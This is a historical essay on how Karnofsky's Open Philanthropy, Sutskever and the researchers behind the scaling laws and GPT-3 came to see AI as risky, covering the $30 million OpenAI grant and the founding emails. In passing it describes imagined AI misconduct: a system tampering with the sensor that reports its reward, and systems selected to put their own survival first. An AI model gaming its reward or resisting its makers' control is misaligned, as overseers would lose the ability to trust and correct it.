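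Karnofsky relied on reports from two representatives, his colleague Howie Lempel and Steinhardt, who had argued alongside him against MIRI's strategy in 2013. In a progress report soon afterwards, Open Philanthropy called the conference a "major update". An open letter published after the conference showed fairly clearly that many people with relevant expertise saw real risks in AI and thought useful research could begin. Karnofsky later added that the letter was too broad to count as an endorsement of *Superintelligence*. The important point to him was that the strong counterarguments he had expected had still not appeared.

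That evidence is less independent than it looks, because some of the AI experts whose concern reassured Karnofsky had been in contact with the risk writers for years. Legg, Hassabis and Suleyman all sat on the conference's organising committee, and Tallinn, whom the Singularity Institute had persuaded years before, helped to pay for the event. The committee also included more conventional figures, such as Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, so the conference did not only bring together people who were already worried. But the concern Karnofsky heard there was partly a result of the Institute's influence on people with better credentials than its own.

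Karnofsky did not start spending heavily at once. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research that same month, according to Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015), and Karnofsky wondered whether the field still needed his money. His team's highest priority was hiring someone for biosecurity, and AI was a second priority alongside geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. By September, the team had moved AI up the list and said it might hire someone full-time, according to GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015). The team spent much of that year working on a $1.2 million grant in the area and then took on Daniel Dewey for a trial period, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*. Dewey had attended the Puerto Rico conference as a research fellow at Bostrom's institute.

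### The unnamed friends in machine learning

Karnofsky says "friends working on AI and machine learning research" told him what their colleagues thought, but he never names these friends. Steinhardt is the obvious candidate, since he often talked with Karnofsky about MIRI and brought back a report from Puerto Rico.

Amodei is a plausible second, but he was still a biologist in 2013 and could not report on speech researchers as a colleague until he joined Baidu in late 2014. He may have told Karnofsky that winter how little they knew of Bostrom's arguments, but no record shows that he did.

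The evidence is firmer that researchers shaped Karnofsky's view of what could be done about the risk. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky explained why he was making the subject a major priority. He saw at least a 10 percent chance that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. He had once thought early technical work would be useless because the important methods would have changed by then. Conversations about open technical problems helped persuade him otherwise, and he listed an approach that Christiano had described in a series of blog posts among those worth pursuing.

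His account of how accidents might happen also resembles Amodei's work. He worried that programmers might specify a different goal from the one they intend, and that systems might fail to detect changes in their surroundings. For example, he imagined a future system that acts outside a video game and learns to tamper with the sensor reporting its reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared a little later, covers all these problems, and Karnofsky added a link to the paper on 24 June.

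Karnofsky and Amodei also gave similar odds of catastrophe. In 2016 Karnofsky had the rough impression that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely, given the precautions he expected people to take, but likely enough to matter a great deal. A year later Amodei called catastrophe a tail risk. Because the two had been talking for six years, it is probably impossible to tell which of them reached this view first.

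Karnofsky therefore could not have passed on a conviction to the researchers, because he did not yet have it, and much of the order of events does not fit a simple account in which the funder primed them. He could still pass on the argument, since a sceptic who keeps arguing about a subject with his friends makes them think about it too. Without him, Amodei would probably not have spent a day in 2013 testing his objections on Yudkowsky. But Amodei recalled reading Yudkowsky by about 2005, so Karnofsky is unlikely to have introduced him to the idea.

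### Advisers, housemates and a $30 million grant

In March 2017 these friendships became part of a formal arrangement when Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended granting OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with a broader proposal, under which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other director.

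Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for work on alignment, close analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably influence the outcome far more than any group that worked only on safety. It also hoped that a tie to a leading laboratory would make safety research more respectable and improve career prospects for people who wanted to do it.

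At the end of its explanation, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Six months earlier, Karnofsky had called his changing social circle a relatively minor influence on his views. At the time, he named only one housemate, Nick Beckstead, formerly of Bostrom's institute, and described the others as sympathetic to effective altruism but not tightly integrated into it. That description would fit Amodei reasonably well but hardly Christiano, who had been close to effective altruism since his student days, so Christiano may have moved in later.

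Open Philanthropy judged that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two organisations best suited to such a partnership, and based this "in large part" on its technical advisers' views. It did not say which advisers it meant, but at least two of them worked for OpenAI, so the funder was relying on some of the people it was supposed to assess. That doesn't make the judgement wrong, and few outsiders in 2017 would have disputed that both laboratories were near the front of the field.

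### The dispute over the grant

Critics have treated those personal ties as a conflict of interest, and some have called for outside review of other decisions by the people involved. Their suspicion grew in August 2017, five months after the grant, when Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such relationships and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives the privacy of staff and grantees as one reason. Staff must still report potentially relevant relationships internally before anyone approves a grant. Open Philanthropy also argues that it would lose some of its best opportunities if it refused every grant involving a personal connection.

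That is a fair defence of making such grants, but it does less to justify keeping the connections private, because outsiders then cannot judge how well the internal check works. The OpenAI disclosure is still public, and without it historians would know much less about how close these people were.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, made a different complaint, about what OpenAI had gained. The $30 million grant was about 3 percent of the billion dollars that people associated with OpenAI. He argued that if the money hardly mattered to the laboratory, it must have wanted something else, most obviously approval from a respected funder of AI safety. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He feared that a newcomer a year later would see one funder supporting both OpenAI and its potential critics and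 mistake this for a consensus.

Commenters replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the recruits it wanted, so it had little need of anyone's endorsement. One added that donors had only pledged the billion dollars, so $30 million might be a large share of the cash it had. Hoffman answered that this would be no better, because he believed OpenAI was increasing the danger. In his view, the grant had either significantly expanded a harmful organisation or mainly given it prestige.

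OpenAI's accounts support the commenter's view of the grant's size. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies total spending of around $32 million. One year's grant payment of $10 million was almost a third of that.

The effect also depends on what OpenAI would have done without the grant. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, later wrote in an online discussion that he saw essentially no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start. It had already started more than a year before the grant. He thought it would most likely have raised its next round of funding and created its for-profit arm somewhat before 2019. Otherwise, its first donors might have given more. He hoped the partnership had slowed AI progress and doubted that it had sped it up.

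A critic in the same discussion compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn with very few winners. Each draw costs money, so a laboratory with $30 million more gets more chances at an impressive model before its funds run out. Moskovitz thought this was a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, and had seen investors pay for a good story and modest milestones.

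He is probably right that OpenAI could have found the money elsewhere, though perhaps on worse terms. But he was defending a decision about his own money, and he had talked it over with Karnofsky first. He was vaguer about the benefits, writing that Karnofsky had encouraged the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, that a single director's effect is hard to establish, and that he was unsure how much he could legally share.

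Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, which is bad, but said that OpenAI had also set useful precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He judged the grant separately from OpenAI's overall effect on the world, because much of the grant's purpose was to gain a say in early decisions. Nobody has published enough about the board's work to show whether he changed any of those decisions.

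### From OpenAI's board to Anthropic

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife had helped to start Anthropic. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, where he worked for researchers he had once funded. According to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025), he was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of increasingly powerful models. He reported to Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws.

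Before he joined the company, critics asked how he could advise on safety standards for AI companies when his wife held shares in two of them. He answered that he regularly disclosed this conflict of interest at the start of meetings. He has also argued that the measures he favours would, if anything, make those shares less valuable. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that he does it for money, but it doesn't address the subtler worry that someone with family and friends at a laboratory may find it easier to believe that the laboratory is doing good.

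### What money and jobs could do

Legg wrote about the danger from AI in 2008, Christiano wrote about it in 2010, and Amodei debated it in 2013. Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy, had made no significant AI grant before 2015, so its money cannot explain how any of them became interested. OpenAI's leaders were also already worried about advanced AI when Open Philanthropy decided to support it, and Open Philanthropy gave that worry as one reason to trust them.

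Funding could sustain such an interest. In 2016 Karnofsky saw little reward in machine learning for studying these risks, and few people at the specialist organisations had much experience of mainstream AI research. A student who worried about AI could easily have moved on to a subject with better prospects. Karnofsky thought philanthropy was especially good at supporting a small field for years while it grew. By the time the careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed him for *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he had joined Anthropic and could list 39 projects for people to take up.

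Money also affects whose views people hear. A funder that looks for grantees with similar values will, after some years, be surrounded by able people who agree with it, even if it never changes anyone's mind. By 2017 Amodei and Christiano lived with Karnofsky and advised the organisation he ran, so the three men's agreement about AI risk shouldn't count as three independent judgements. What each man wrote before they were so closely tied is better evidence.

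Unlike Amodei and Christiano, researchers who joined OpenAI after the grant entered a laboratory that already had a safety team and a director charged with overseeing its work. Anyone who first saw a scaling trend there would almost certainly have heard from respected colleagues why it might be dangerous.

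## Ilya Sutskever and the founding of OpenAI

Sutskever helped build AlexNet in 2012, and his first documented meeting with the risk writers came more than two years later. Legg, Christiano and Amodei had all encountered the risk writers' argument before AlexNet. Judging by dates alone, Sutskever is the most likely of the four to have started worrying independently. But he wrote about the worry while at OpenAI, whose two chairmen, Altman and Musk, had both publicly recommended Bostrom's book.

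### Large networks, 2012 to 2014

AlexNet had about 60 million parameters and took five or six days to train on two graphics cards. Sutskever moved to Google in 2013 and applied much the same approach to language. With his colleagues Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, he trained one network to turn an English sentence into a long list of numbers and a second to write a French sentence from that list. Together the networks had 384 million parameters and trained for about ten days on eight cards. Each extra layer noticeably improved the predictions. A group of five such systems scored 34.8 on the standard measure of translation quality, compared with 33.3 for a conventional translation program.

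When Sutskever presented this work in December 2014, he told his audience that with a large dataset and a very big network, "success is guaranteed". He reasoned that nerve cells are slow, so whatever a person does in a tenth of a second can involve only about ten steps in a row, and a network with ten layers ought to be able to learn it. This argument covers quick judgements such as recognising a face, but not running a company or pursuing a goal for years, so someone could accept it without expecting AGI, let alone dangerous AGI.

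Sutskever had also seen networks fail in strange ways. In 2013 he and several colleagues reported that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a network mistake it for something else entirely. Amodei later gave unexpected failures as a reason for his interest in safety. Sutskever seems to have treated this failure as an engineering problem. In July 2017 he told Musk that OpenAI would completely solve it by the end of August, but it did not.

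### DeepMind colleagues and Puerto Rico

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, so Legg and Hassabis became Sutskever's colleagues. He worked with DeepMind on AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go, and co-authored the paper about it. Legg had been writing about the danger of AGI since 2008, and Sutskever could easily have heard the argument from him or from others there. This is evidence of contact, but it doesn't show that Sutskever learned to worry about AI from them.

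The conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 is better evidence. Sutskever, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk and Legg all attended it, a month after Sutskever's talk on translation. The conference had a confidentiality rule, and nobody has published what Sutskever said or thought there. But after a weekend with those attendees, he had almost certainly heard why some people expected AI to cause a catastrophe.

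### Founders who shared Bostrom's fear but not his remedy

A few months before he proposed a laboratory to Musk, Altman called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had read on AI risk. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails released through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote that he thought almost definitely nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In June he suggested that the lab's mission be to build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as a basic requirement.

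The early plans included safeguards against dangerous AI. In October Altman suggested a "Safety Board" whose additional approval would be needed before the laboratory released anything dangerous, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). In November Musk wrote that he ought to act on his belief that AI was potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat". The same month Altman planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. He named Musk, himself and Sutskever as the first directors.

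None of the unredacted emails mentions Bostrom. This is only weak evidence against his influence, since people who have read a book rarely cite it when discussing salaries and bylaws. Musk also had a more personal motive. According to Fortune (2026), he testified in 2026 that he started OpenAI after Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "specieist" for putting people ahead of machines. In his emails, Musk repeatedly brought up Hassabis, whom he suspected of wanting sole control of AGI.

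Bostrom had described how a fast takeoff could give one project control of the future. He called such a power a "singleton" and thought it might turn out well or badly, depending on its aims. Musk and Altman mainly feared that Google would control it, and they proposed spreading the technology as widely as possible. Greg Brockman, another founder, explained to Musk in March 2016 that if many agents had roughly equal abilities, they could restrain any bad one. That might work if AI improved gradually, but it would not correct a machine with the wrong goals, and it would let more people build one. The founders therefore got part of their concern from Bostrom, but their proposal was close to the opposite of what his argument suggests.

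Sutskever became involved in the project through a dinner in Menlo Park, California, in the summer of 2015. Brockman testified that the guests met to talk about AGI (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). No transcript exists, and the guests' later accounts are mostly about whether a new laboratory could still compete with Google. Sutskever accepted the job that December and turned down an offer of $6 million a year from Google, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. He evidently cared about more than pay, but the research may have motivated him as much as the danger did.

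Brockman and Sutskever signed the post that announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015. They wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could help society, and equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society if people built or used it wrongly. This is the earliest warning in the founding documents to carry Sutskever's name.

### The email of 2 January 2016

Three weeks later, someone wrote to Musk to complain that Musk and his colleagues were praising open-source AI as if it would solve the safety problem. The sender thought the approach might increase the danger, and linked to "Should AI Be Open?", a post on Slate Star Codex, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who had become known as a writer on LessWrong. The sender's name is hidden in the archive, but The Verge identifies him as Hassabis.

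Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever, Altman and Brockman, and Sutskever answered within an hour. He wrote that the article was about a "hard takeoff", in which AI rapidly improves far beyond human ability. If that happened and a safe AI were harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from the result, and that it was fine not to share the science, though openness was useful for recruiting in the meantime. Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's email.

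This is firm proof that Sutskever had encountered the risk writers' ideas. Within 48 minutes of receiving the link, he restated one of their central arguments, including both of its assumptions. He either read the article quickly or already knew the argument. The phrase "hard takeoff" is more typical of Yudkowsky's circle than of Bostrom's book, where the usual term is "fast takeoff", but Sutskever may have taken it from the article.

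It is less clear what Sutskever believed. He introduced both assumptions with "if" and did not say how likely either was. The argument still changed his view of policy, or at least gave him a reason for one he already held. Critics have read the email less kindly. OpenAI released it in March 2024 to show that Musk had agreed to less openness (Fortune, 2024), and a company that wants to keep its methods secret can benefit commercially from an argument about safety. But in January 2016, when he wrote it, OpenAI was a three-week-old nonprofit with nothing to sell.

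The argument passed from a blogger with roots in LessWrong to the head of DeepMind, then to Musk and finally to Sutskever. By 2016 a researcher at a leading laboratory could encounter such arguments without looking for them, because a competitor might send them to his employer.

### From key ideas to computing power

Sutskever's emails show that he came gradually to the view that scale would lead to AGI, though popular accounts often describe him as having known it all along. In February 2016 Musk wrote that AI didn't sound very hard and that linking many deep networks together was probably much of the answer. Sutskever replied that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing, and that top people produce such ideas. He thought large computer clusters were very much worth having but said they "play a less important role". He added that computers might also be too slow, but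 that there was no way to tell.

By June 2017 Sutskever was telling Musk that 95 percent of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. Researchers had recently learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of processors, so an experiment could be 100 times larger and take about as long as before. OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that AGI would require billions of dollars of computing.

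On 12 July 2017, Sutskever wrote that faster hardware determines which breakthroughs are possible. He argued that the previous five years had shown that neural networks were right all along and had only needed modern hardware. Breakthroughs, he wrote, had always come from models that took between seven and ten days to train, because researchers lose track of slower experiments and use bigger models if an experiment finishes sooner. He compared the hardware to a particle accelerator, since physicists still need ideas but cannot make up for a machine that is too small.

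He expected hardware for deep learning to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, which would make it at least 10,000 times faster. He thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use so much computing power that researchers would have a real chance of "waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. Finding the algorithm would take another two to four years, which put AGI at roughly 2023 to 2025. He thought the hardware would cost less than $10 billion. He also predicted that within three years AI would prove a long-standing open theorem, consistently win programming contests and completely solve robotics. He was several years early about theorems and programming, and robotics remains unsolved.

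OpenAI's work on Dota 2, a complex team video game, contributed a lot to this change. Brockman testified that the first program ran on 16 processor cores. The team doubled the number of cores every week, and the program kept getting about twice as good. They expected the improvement to taper off, but it never did. Lopatto and Lawler call this the most notable part of the project. In April 2018 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, relayed Altman's report that the program's sharp improvement was making people inside OpenAI worry that AGI might come sooner than they had thought.

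That last message is rare evidence, written at the time, that a scaling trend made researchers more anxious. It is second-hand and does not name Sutskever. The people it describes also worked at a laboratory with a safety team and a written commitment to avoid a dangerous race, so they already had a reason to find an early date alarming.

By 2014, before any documented contact with Bostrom or Yudkowsky, Sutskever believed that large networks would learn difficult tasks. In 2017, eighteen months after explaining the hard takeoff argument to Musk, he first predicted that computing power could bring AGI within a few years. The surviving documents therefore place his exposure to AI-risk arguments before the forecast that makes the danger urgent.

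### Who would control AGI

Sutskever's strongest warning from this period was about Musk. In September 2017 the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company that Musk wanted to control initially. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him and Altman that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, so it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could do the same. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive.

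A researcher can fear this without a theory of machine goals, just by believing that AGI will be very powerful and that powerful people sometimes keep power after promising to give it up. Musk's conduct in the negotiation was enough evidence for the second belief.

In the same letter, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let the prospect of money distract them from the question of control, because the implications of success had seemed too hubristic to consider. They compared their mistake to that of AI experts who see no safety issue "because they don't really believe that they'll build AGI". Clark made nearly the same argument about Amodei eight years later, that anyone who expects the technology to work will be concerned. Sutskever was therefore explaining the link between capability and concern in this way by 2017. But by then he had spent almost two years among people who already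 made the connection, so he may have learned the explanation along with the concern.

Sutskever was still worried about power in 2025. In a deposition that year for the same lawsuit, which *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces in part, he said that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at gaining power. He said that choosing that person would be a lot like choosing between politicians, and that it would be very hard for a saint to get the job.

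### Superintelligence, from 2019 to Safe Superintelligence

In the documentary *iHuman*, released in 2019, the year before GPT-3, Sutskever described a danger from the machines themselves. He said that an AGI might not hate people, but would treat them roughly as people treat animals when they build a road between two cities without asking the animals' permission. He also thought natural selection would favour systems that put their own survival first, unless their makers gave them the right goals. AI-risk writers commonly use the road example to explain why a machine could be lethal without malice.

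He gave a fuller account in an interview that appeared on 17 July 2023, though he probably recorded it in May, soon after OpenAI published its proposals for governing superintelligence. *Ilya Sutskever’s thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)* (2023) transcribes the relevant part. He considered it valid to worry about existing tools, but his own concern was with systems perhaps a decade away. An AGI would be something like a colleague, while a superintelligence would be far more capable than that. He saw three problems:

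- **Alignment.** A superintelligence, like a nuclear reactor, has to stay safe through an earthquake or a deliberate attack.
- **Human interests.** People would control these systems, and "who knows what's going to happen" then. He hoped that the superintelligence itself would help to solve the problem.
- **Natural selection.** Even if everything went well at first, ideas and organisations would go on evolving, and a good arrangement might not last. People might respond by becoming part AI.

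In this account, scaling trends matter only as Sutskever's reason to expect AI to become very powerful. He argued that anything so powerful would obviously need controls, not that larger networks had shown signs of hostile goals. His reasoning is closer to ordinary prudence than to Bostrom's detailed case.

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, with a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI warned in the announcement that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. It is uncertain how much of the team's plan was Sutskever's own. A commenter on the transcript observed that OpenAI had published most of the technical content before he became a leader of the team. But WIRED reports that when he testified in May 2026, he called the team's work the most important at OpenAI "for the long term".

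Sutskever's part in removing Altman in November 2023 is weaker evidence of his fears about AI than many assumed at the time. He testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he saw as a pattern of lying by Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). When executives warned that the company would collapse, the director Helen Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever said in his deposition that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that she was definitely wrong then.

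Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded its Superalignment team shortly afterwards. The next month he and two partners founded Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only intended product was a safe superintelligent system. They planned to increase the system's abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Sutskever said he meant safety in the sense of nuclear safety, a comparison he had also made a year earlier.

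### What the shared vocabulary can prove

Much of Sutskever's language has a close counterpart in *Superintelligence*, but most of it could also have come from somewhere else.

| Sutskever's idea | Date | Counterpart in Bostrom | Another possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard takeoff | 2016 | Fast takeoff | The article Hassabis sent |
| AGI dictatorship | 2017 | A singleton with bad aims | Musk's demands and the rivalry with DeepMind |
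| Selection for self-preserving AI | 2019 | Competition among many AIs | Evolutionary biology |
| Superintelligence as a word and a separate stage | 2023 | The subject of the book | Legg's thesis, or common usage by then |
| Asking a superintelligence for help | 2023 | Letting an AI work out what people would want | Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition |

The early entries are stronger evidence. In January 2016 few deep learning researchers used the term "hard takeoff", and Sutskever used it correctly while discussing an article by someone from LessWrong. By 2023 the word "superintelligence" was in newspapers, so using it is almost no evidence of what a person had read. Similar vocabulary also can't show when someone began to worry, because a researcher who was already uneasy would naturally adopt the available terms after meeting people who used them.

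Sutskever was probably not close to the effective altruists around Amodei and Christiano. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board with him for about four years, yet Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had only "vague knowledge" that Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy. Witnesses tend to answer narrowly, but Amodei or Christiano could hardly have given that answer. If the risk argument influenced Sutskever, he more likely encountered it through DeepMind, the Puerto Rico conference and OpenAI's other founders.

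The released emails begin in May 2015, so they don't cover the years between AlexNet and Puerto Rico, when Sutskever might have become worried by himself. The lawyers in the case wanted to know who had promised what to whom, and had little reason to ask him what he read in 2013. The documents would probably look the same whether AlexNet had worried him in 2012 or he had read *Superintelligence* the week it came out. Since OpenAI's founders had read Bostrom, the lack of a reference to his book is weak evidence that Sutskever became worried independently. A letter or an interview from before January 2015 in which he called AGI dangerous would be much stronger evidence.

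## The group behind the scaling laws and GPT-3 at OpenAI

Sutskever's emails leave a gap before 2015, but several colleagues who measured OpenAI's scaling laws and worked on GPT-3 have described how they came to AI. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann, Chris Olah and Jack Clark all co-founded Anthropic with Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. At least four of the six had met Dario before they worked at OpenAI, so it is hard to separate the effect of the scaling trends on them from the influence of a friend who had been arguing about AI risk since 2011.

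All of them except Mann took part in *Building Anthropic*, a filmed conversation published by Anthropic. They recorded it in 2023 or later, when they were running a company known for its concern with safety. The film and a few other sources give rough dates for five of the six routes.

| Person | Earliest documented link to AI-risk ideas or their advocates | Convinced by scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Jared Kaplan | Friendship with Amodei from graduate school; discussed the subject with Karnofsky in May 2016 | 2019, by his own measurements |
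| Sam McCandlish | A talk with Amodei shortly before they worked together | Perhaps in the same talk |
| Tom Brown | "CFAR" in 2015 | Gradually, after joining OpenAI in 2016 |
| Chris Olah | Met Amodei between about 2011 and 2013 | By 2021 |
| Jack Clark | Met Amodei in 2015 | From 2014, by his own graphs |

### Two physicists and the friend who recruited them

Kaplan was a physics professor for about six years before he moved to AI. He and Amodei spent time together as graduate students, and both held Hertz Foundation fellowships, according to the foundation's *Dario Amodei*. Friends told Kaplan that AI was becoming important, but he was "really skeptical", he recalled in Y Combinator's *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI* (2025). People had worked on AI for 50 years, and the methods he had heard of as a student did not excite him. Amodei says he never explicitly pitched the field to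 Kaplan, but kept showing him what AI models could do and pointing out how general they were until Kaplan agreed.

Before he worked on AI himself, Kaplan discussed AI risk with Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, May 24, 2016* (2016) covers how to draw physicists into AI research, especially research on reducing the risks. Kaplan suggested either a two-day conference for a couple of dozen junior physicists and five to ten senior ones, or a first meeting to win over some senior people, who would then lend credibility to a second meeting for juniors. He thought grants could redirect scientists if they reached tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

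He expected physicists to be hard to persuade. Most did not consider such work important, and they had seen people promote other fields based on results that later proved false. A research agenda, some published papers and a few credible supporters would probably not impress them.

The notes show that Kaplan knew there was a case for AI safety research about three years before he measured the scaling laws. They don't show whether he was worried himself, because he was describing his colleagues. He also told Karnofsky that physicists often change fields through people they know, and that a company would probably hire a few young ones and then recruit their friends. OpenAI recruited its physicists in much this way. Amodei brought in Kaplan, who helped recruit McCandlish.

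Kaplan's question about scaling came from physics. He had heard that big data mattered, so he asked how big the data should be and how much it helped. When AI researchers told him that learning converged exponentially, he asked whether they were sure it wasn't a power law. He told Y Combinator that the trends turned out to be as precise as anything in physics or astronomy, and that they gave his team "a lot of conviction" that AI would keep getting smarter. He would have found that interesting even if AI were harmless. In Nature and Science Podcast's *Looking Back at AI Scaling with Anthropic Co-Founder Jared Kaplan* (2023), he attributed his interest in AI to curiosity about the mind and to the dramatic progress of neural networks.

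In the founders' film, he gave a more practical reason for starting Anthropic. He said AI was on a very steep trajectory, and he wanted to work with people he trusted to make it go well. His case fits the explanation that both the argument and the trends were necessary, since he knew of the argument by 2016 and acted after the evidence from scaling. But it is unclear when he became concerned. He may have been uneasy in 2016, or he may have treated Karnofsky's question as a puzzle about recruitment.

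McCandlish earned a doctorate in theoretical physics at Stanford and was a research lead at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020, according to NeuronFeed's *Sam McCandlish*. He is apparently the founder who recalls that Amodei invited him to the office and told him everything about AI. Amodei probably covered "the big blob of compute", his name for the view that computing power and data matter more than clever design. He probably also explained how to count a network's parameters and how many neurons the brain has. Legg had compared computers with the brain in much the same way.

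McCandlish left thinking that "this stuff is much more serious than I realized". He could have meant that it was dangerous, or only that it was closer than he had thought. Either way, he learned about both the trend and its importance from Amodei in one sitting, so his agreement adds little independent evidence.

Kaplan suggested why physicists might have been quicker than AI researchers to accept both ideas. He thought that the "AI winter", when the field had failed to deliver on its promises and lost its reputation, had left AI researchers afraid of ambitious claims. That fear also discouraged talk of danger, because caring about safety requires first believing that AI could be very powerful. Physicists, he joked, are arrogant and have no such inhibition. If he is right, a willingness to take very large ideas seriously led the group both to bet on scale and to worry about AI. This is the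 common-cause explanation, offered by one of the people it describes. It accounts for the group's boldness better than its fears, because a bold physicist could just as easily have concluded that powerful AI would be wonderful.

### Brown and the advice to learn decision theory

Tom Brown studied computer science and brain science at MIT and co-founded Grouper, a start-up that arranged drinks between groups of friends. The Org's *Tom Brown* lists "CFAR in 2015" under his education. This is presumably the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that grew out of the Singularity Institute and teaches reasoning techniques. If so, he had probably met people who took AI risk seriously before he started working on AI.

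In the film, one of the founders recalls telling his advisers in 2016 that he had worked in start-ups and hoped to contribute to AI safety, but wasn't great at mathematics. The speaker is almost certainly Brown, because the details match his career. Some advisers said he would need to be "super good at decision theory". Others did not expect any very dramatic kind of AI. Only a few encouraged him.

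Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose between actions. MIRI worked on it because the standard theories lead to odd choices for a machine that can predict copies of itself or be predicted by others. In 2016, few people outside MIRI's circle would have said that someone had to learn decision theory before working on AI safety. Amodei and Olah were about to publish a list of safety problems in terms that any machine learning engineer could follow. Brown did not name his advisers, but some of them had probably picked up MIRI's view of AI safety.

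The advice could easily have kept him out, and he hesitated for six months before writing to people at OpenAI, who told him he could help with safety by doing engineering. Summify's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), a summary of another interview, adds that he had spent six months teaching himself machine learning and got in by offering to do jobs such as building a test environment for the video game *StarCraft*. He was one of OpenAI's first 20 or so employees. He left for Google Brain, then returned to OpenAI and led the engineering of GPT-3.

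Brown is the clearest example in this group of someone who was concerned about AI before he believed in the scaling trend. He compared the early recruits to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who doubted that an atomic bomb would work but decided the question was worth pursuing because it would matter so much if it did. As Brown remembers it, in 2015 and 2016 there was some evidence that AI might be a big deal and plenty of reason for doubt. Effective altruists often make this kind of argument, which is based on the size of the stakes and doesn't require evidence of a scaling trend.

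The founder in charge of computing power, Tom Brown, says in the film that he did not at first expect AI to move fast but changed his mind over time. Zero G Talent's *Tom Brown* lists him as Anthropic's chief compute officer. According to Summify, scaling laws then strengthened his belief in what large models could do. He had already changed careers by then, so the trends mainly affected how soon he expected powerful AI.

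Mann was another architect of GPT-3. In the interview *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, he says that his best case at Anthropic is to "affect the future of humanity". This describes his ambition as a founder, but it doesn't show whether he encountered the argument for AI risk or the scaling trends first.

### Olah at 19

Olah had no degree and had not worked as a physicist. He was born in Canada in 1992 or 1993 and left university at 18 to support a friend accused of terrorism, according to the encyclopedia entry *Chris Olah*. He then won a Thiel Fellowship, which Peter Thiel, an early backer of DeepMind, set up for young people who skip or leave university. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he says the adults in his life accepted his plans only after he received the fellowship's $100,000.

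At 19, Olah visited the San Francisco Bay Area for the first time and met Amodei and Kaplan, then postdoctoral researchers. His age puts the visit between 2011 and 2013. Amodei discussed friendly AI with Tallinn in 2011 and debated it with Yudkowsky in 2013. Olah therefore met someone early on who knew the risk writers' case well, but their meeting doesn't show that they discussed it.

The two men later had neighbouring desks at Google Brain, where they wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Olah remembers talking to about 20 researchers there to build support for the paper. He now thinks it mostly covered the wrong problems, but he values it as an effort to get credible people to agree that the subject was real.

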